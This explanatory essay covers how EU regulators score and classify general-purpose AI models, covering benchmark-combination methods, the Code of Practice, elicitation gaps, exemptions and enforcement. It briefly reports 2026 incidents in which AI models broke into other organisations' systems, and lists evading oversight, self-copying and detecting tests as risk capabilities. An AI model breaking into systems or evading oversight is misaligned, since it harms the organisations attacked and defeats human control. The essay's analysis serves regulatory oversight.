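Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmark scores by principal components analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Suppose six invented models take two tests:

| Model | Science | Programming | First component | Second component |
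|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 46% | −1.98 | 0 |
| B | 46% | 58% | −0.28 | 0 |
| C | 54% | 62% | 0.28 | 0 |
| D | 78% | 74% | 1.98 | 0 |
| Scientist | 70% | 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| Programmer | 30% | 70% | 0 | −1.41 |

The first step is to put the tests on the same scale. Science scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and programming scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so model D is 1.4 standard deviations above average on both. When two tests tend to rise together, the weighted sum that varies most gives them equal weight:

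first component = 0.71 × science + 0.71 × programming

The second component is 0.71 times the difference between the two standardised scores. Here the first component accounts for two-thirds of the variation and the second for the rest. If a regulator used only the first component and set the threshold at model C's score, both specialists would fall below it. Yet the science specialist outscores C by 16 points in science, and the programming specialist outscores it by eight in programming.

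Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the method to 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). With each score expressed as a fraction, their formula is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

This first component accounted for 69% of the variation. As an illustration, they set the threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99. Eight models scored higher. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have reached the threshold with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

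The models' ranking changed little when the researchers added random errors or removed any one benchmark, so they concluded that the method was robust enough for practical use. But a stable overall ranking doesn't settle how to classify models near the cutoff, and testing mistakes are often larger than the errors the researchers added. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, ranked fifth.

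To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. For example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 49.9% because of a token limit, so this rule would have kept one of the strongest models of early 2025 out of the class. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a higher mathematics score than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

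They recommend that regulators specify exactly how to run each test. If a regulator used the same methods as a company and got much better results, the regulator's results would count. They don't require the best possible scaffold, because they need to measure only the differences between models. This works only if better scaffolds help every model about equally, but Naptime helped some models more than others.

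### Four abilities rated separately

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address a different legal question, which is whether a model is general-purpose at all. They started with 14 mental abilities, much like the list Hernández-Orallo offered the OECD, and kept the four they considered most relevant:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
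- learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They use ADeLe to find the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time in each of four domains. They propose adjusting the levels to human performance, so that a given level means the same thing in every domain. A regulator could then average the four levels or count how many reach a set threshold.

Burden and colleagues' trial used ADeLe's existing levels without that adjustment. They suggest that a threshold of about 4 would match what experts consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, so it would fail, as would Llama-3.1-405B with 3.73. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output would pass with 4.13. All three easily meet the explanatory note's guide of a billion parameters. Burden and colleagues found that the choice of threshold mattered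 much more than the kind of average, and they leave that choice to regulators.

The two methods can rank a specialised model differently. Here are two invented models:

| | Mathematician | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% | 42% |
| MATH | 95% | 45% |
| HumanEval | 80% | 88% |
| Score by Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula | 1.87 | 0.82 |
| Level in quantitative and logical reasoning | 5.5 | 4.2 |
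| Level in each of the other three domains | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Average of the four levels | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The mathematician scores higher on the formula because its mathematics score makes up for weaker general knowledge, while the all-rounder has the higher average across the four domains. If regulators set the thresholds at 0.99 on the formula, which is GPT-4o's score, and 4 on the average, the mathematician would count as having high-impact capabilities but not as general-purpose, and the reverse would be true of the all-rounder. Neither would face the strictest duties, because those require both.

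Such disagreements may be rare among mainstream models. Three models appear in both studies, and both methods rank o1-mini first, GPT-4o second and Llama-3.1-405B third.

Omitting a model specialized in virology would be more serious than omitting one specialized in mathematics. In a third study from the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can be behind the frontier in general ability and still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. He proposes that either high general ability or poor results on tests for specific harms could put a model in the systemic-risk class. To limit testing, most models would first take only a basic screen for general ability, manipulation and loss of control. That screen could miss a virology model unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

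### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on these duties, came out in July 2025. It lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk and describes the list as non-exhaustive. They are of very different kinds:

- **Harms:** cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; serious violations of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception.
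- **Mental skills:** learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting; reasoning about itself, including whether it is being tested.
- **Independent action:** working autonomously; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research.
- **Inputs and tools:** handling several kinds of media; using tools; controlling physical systems.

The four groupings are only a rough guide, because one cyberattack could involve entries from every group. The list has no levels, so nobody can use it to rate a model as they could with the OECD's scales. It works better as a checklist to use when looking for risks.

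Companies must assess four risks, in addition to any others they identify: weapons of the kinds listed above, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each company sets its own tiers of capability for each risk, so two companies can use different tiers for the same risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

The Code also requires companies to reduce the risk of under-elicitation by using state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more computation. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant misusers could do and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. This is close to the condition in the inability argument, but how strict it is depends heavily on which misusers a company considers relevant. In its rules on protecting a model's weights from theft, the Code describes one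 kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such figures for the people testers must match.

Testers also need time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, twice what METR had for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements and the failure of safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A company could estimate part of it with password-locked models. If its elicitation methods recover 80% of the performance hidden by the lock, and they raise an ordinary model's score by 40 points, the full improvement might be 50 points, so the margin should be at least 10 points. It would probably need to be larger, because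 an artificial lock may be easier to undo than an ordinary model's failure to show a capability.

### How weak elicitation could win an exemption

A company has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication or one that has been through the full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

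1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general ability and the particular risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company must still test the model and report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. But it no longer needs independent evaluators to test the model for that risk, and it doesn't have to give outsiders free access for testing after release.

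A company could wrongly get this exemption if its elicitation were weak. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo had been the reference model for GPT-4 Turbo, and the company had tested both on Meta's hacking exercises. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, the models averaged 0.19 and 0.20, a difference the company could have called negligible. With Naptime, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. Testing both models in the same way would not have prevented the mistake, because Meta's set-up hid the newer model's advantage.

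The general benchmarks would probably have prevented the exemption in that case, since GPT-4 Turbo was better at most things. But they can fail too. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all four benchmarks, so it would have met the general half of the second condition. A mistake that large is easy to see in the transcripts. It would be harder to notice that a weak scaffold had hidden the progress of a model trained specifically for hacking if its general ability had not improved.

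Such an exemption would breach the Code, because the benchmarks used to justify it must meet the full elicitation standard. The breach would be hard to notice, though, because a company with the exemption no longer needs the independent evaluators who might have tried a better scaffold.

The AI Office receives the scores, a description of the elicitation and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples have a 67% chance of including at least one affected run if a fault affects 20% of runs, but only a 23% chance if it affects 5%. The Office can ask for more samples, but they would not show what the model could have done with tools it didn't have during the test.

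Small increases could also add up. The Code lets companies disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't clearly stop them from using an exempt model as the next reference. If each of ten models scored two points higher than the one before, the last would be 20 points above the original. Companies could prevent this by always comparing new models with the original reference. To guard against weak elicitation, the AI Office could have an outside evaluator retest the new model and its reference with a stronger scaffold before it accepts an exemption.

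### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks and have models withdrawn. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its powers if those are not enough.

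*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

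The Commission later asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes this request and an open letter calling for full enforcement. Its signatories argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results.

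The Office has scientific help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Staffing may still be a problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

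### What regulators can compare

The AI Office can compare training computation across companies and years, provided the companies' figures are accurate. Test scores are much harder to compare because companies use different scaffolds, budgets and model versions. Even one model can get very different scores from two testers, as Claude Sonnet 3.6 did. The Office receives more detail about elicitation than companies usually publish, so it can often tell that two scores aren't comparable, but it can't calculate what one company's model would have scored under another's set-up.

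Comparisons over time have a similar problem. A company that never changes its test set-up may underestimate newer models that make better use of tools and tokens, but if it improves the set-up, part of the rise in scores comes from the change in testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, which keeps the tests useful but means that scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable. Even on unchanged benchmarks, recalculating their formula with new models can change an old model's score. ADeLe's levels do not shift in this way.

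Giving several models both the old and new tests would let officials link the two sets of scores. The AI Office could also use its access to run the same private tests on every company's leading models. It could use a small token budget to compare the models and a large one closer to an attacker's.

### Three American proposals

Three proposals from members of the US Congress would also rely on evaluations, though none has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

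The three proposals differ in how their evaluations would affect companies. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could see how staff elicit a model's abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have no fixed standard to test against.

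The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a measure of capability that stays comparable as models and tests change.

### Is a separate list for each risk enough?

The best argument for separate lists is that regulators can use them without waiting for an agreed list of mental abilities. Vanschoren points out that a general reasoning test might miss a model's ability to produce dangerous biological information, while a test written to detect that ability would find it. Experts can also update the list for one risk without reopening the others. A model's rank on a general scale is of little use to a company deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards against misuse in biology.

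However, regulators can't tell from separate lists which models to test. Giving every model a full set of biology, hacking and manipulation tests would be expensive, so Vanschoren, like Hobbhahn and colleagues, starts with a cheaper screen. Some abilities, such as planning, also matter to several risks. If each group of experts measures planning in its own way, regulators may not notice that one improvement in it has made a model more dangerous in several areas. A list of known risks can't include a harm that nobody has thought of, though the Code partly allows for this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

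These objections support adding a small set of shared tests to the lists for each risk, but they don't show that regulators need a complete taxonomy. The shared tests could be fairly rough if officials set a low threshold for further testing and added a few questions on biology and hacking, so that they would be less likely to miss a dangerous specialized model. Some harmless models would be tested unnecessarily as a result.

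Separate lists work least well for loss of control because experts can't start from the steps people would have to take, as they can for a biological weapon.
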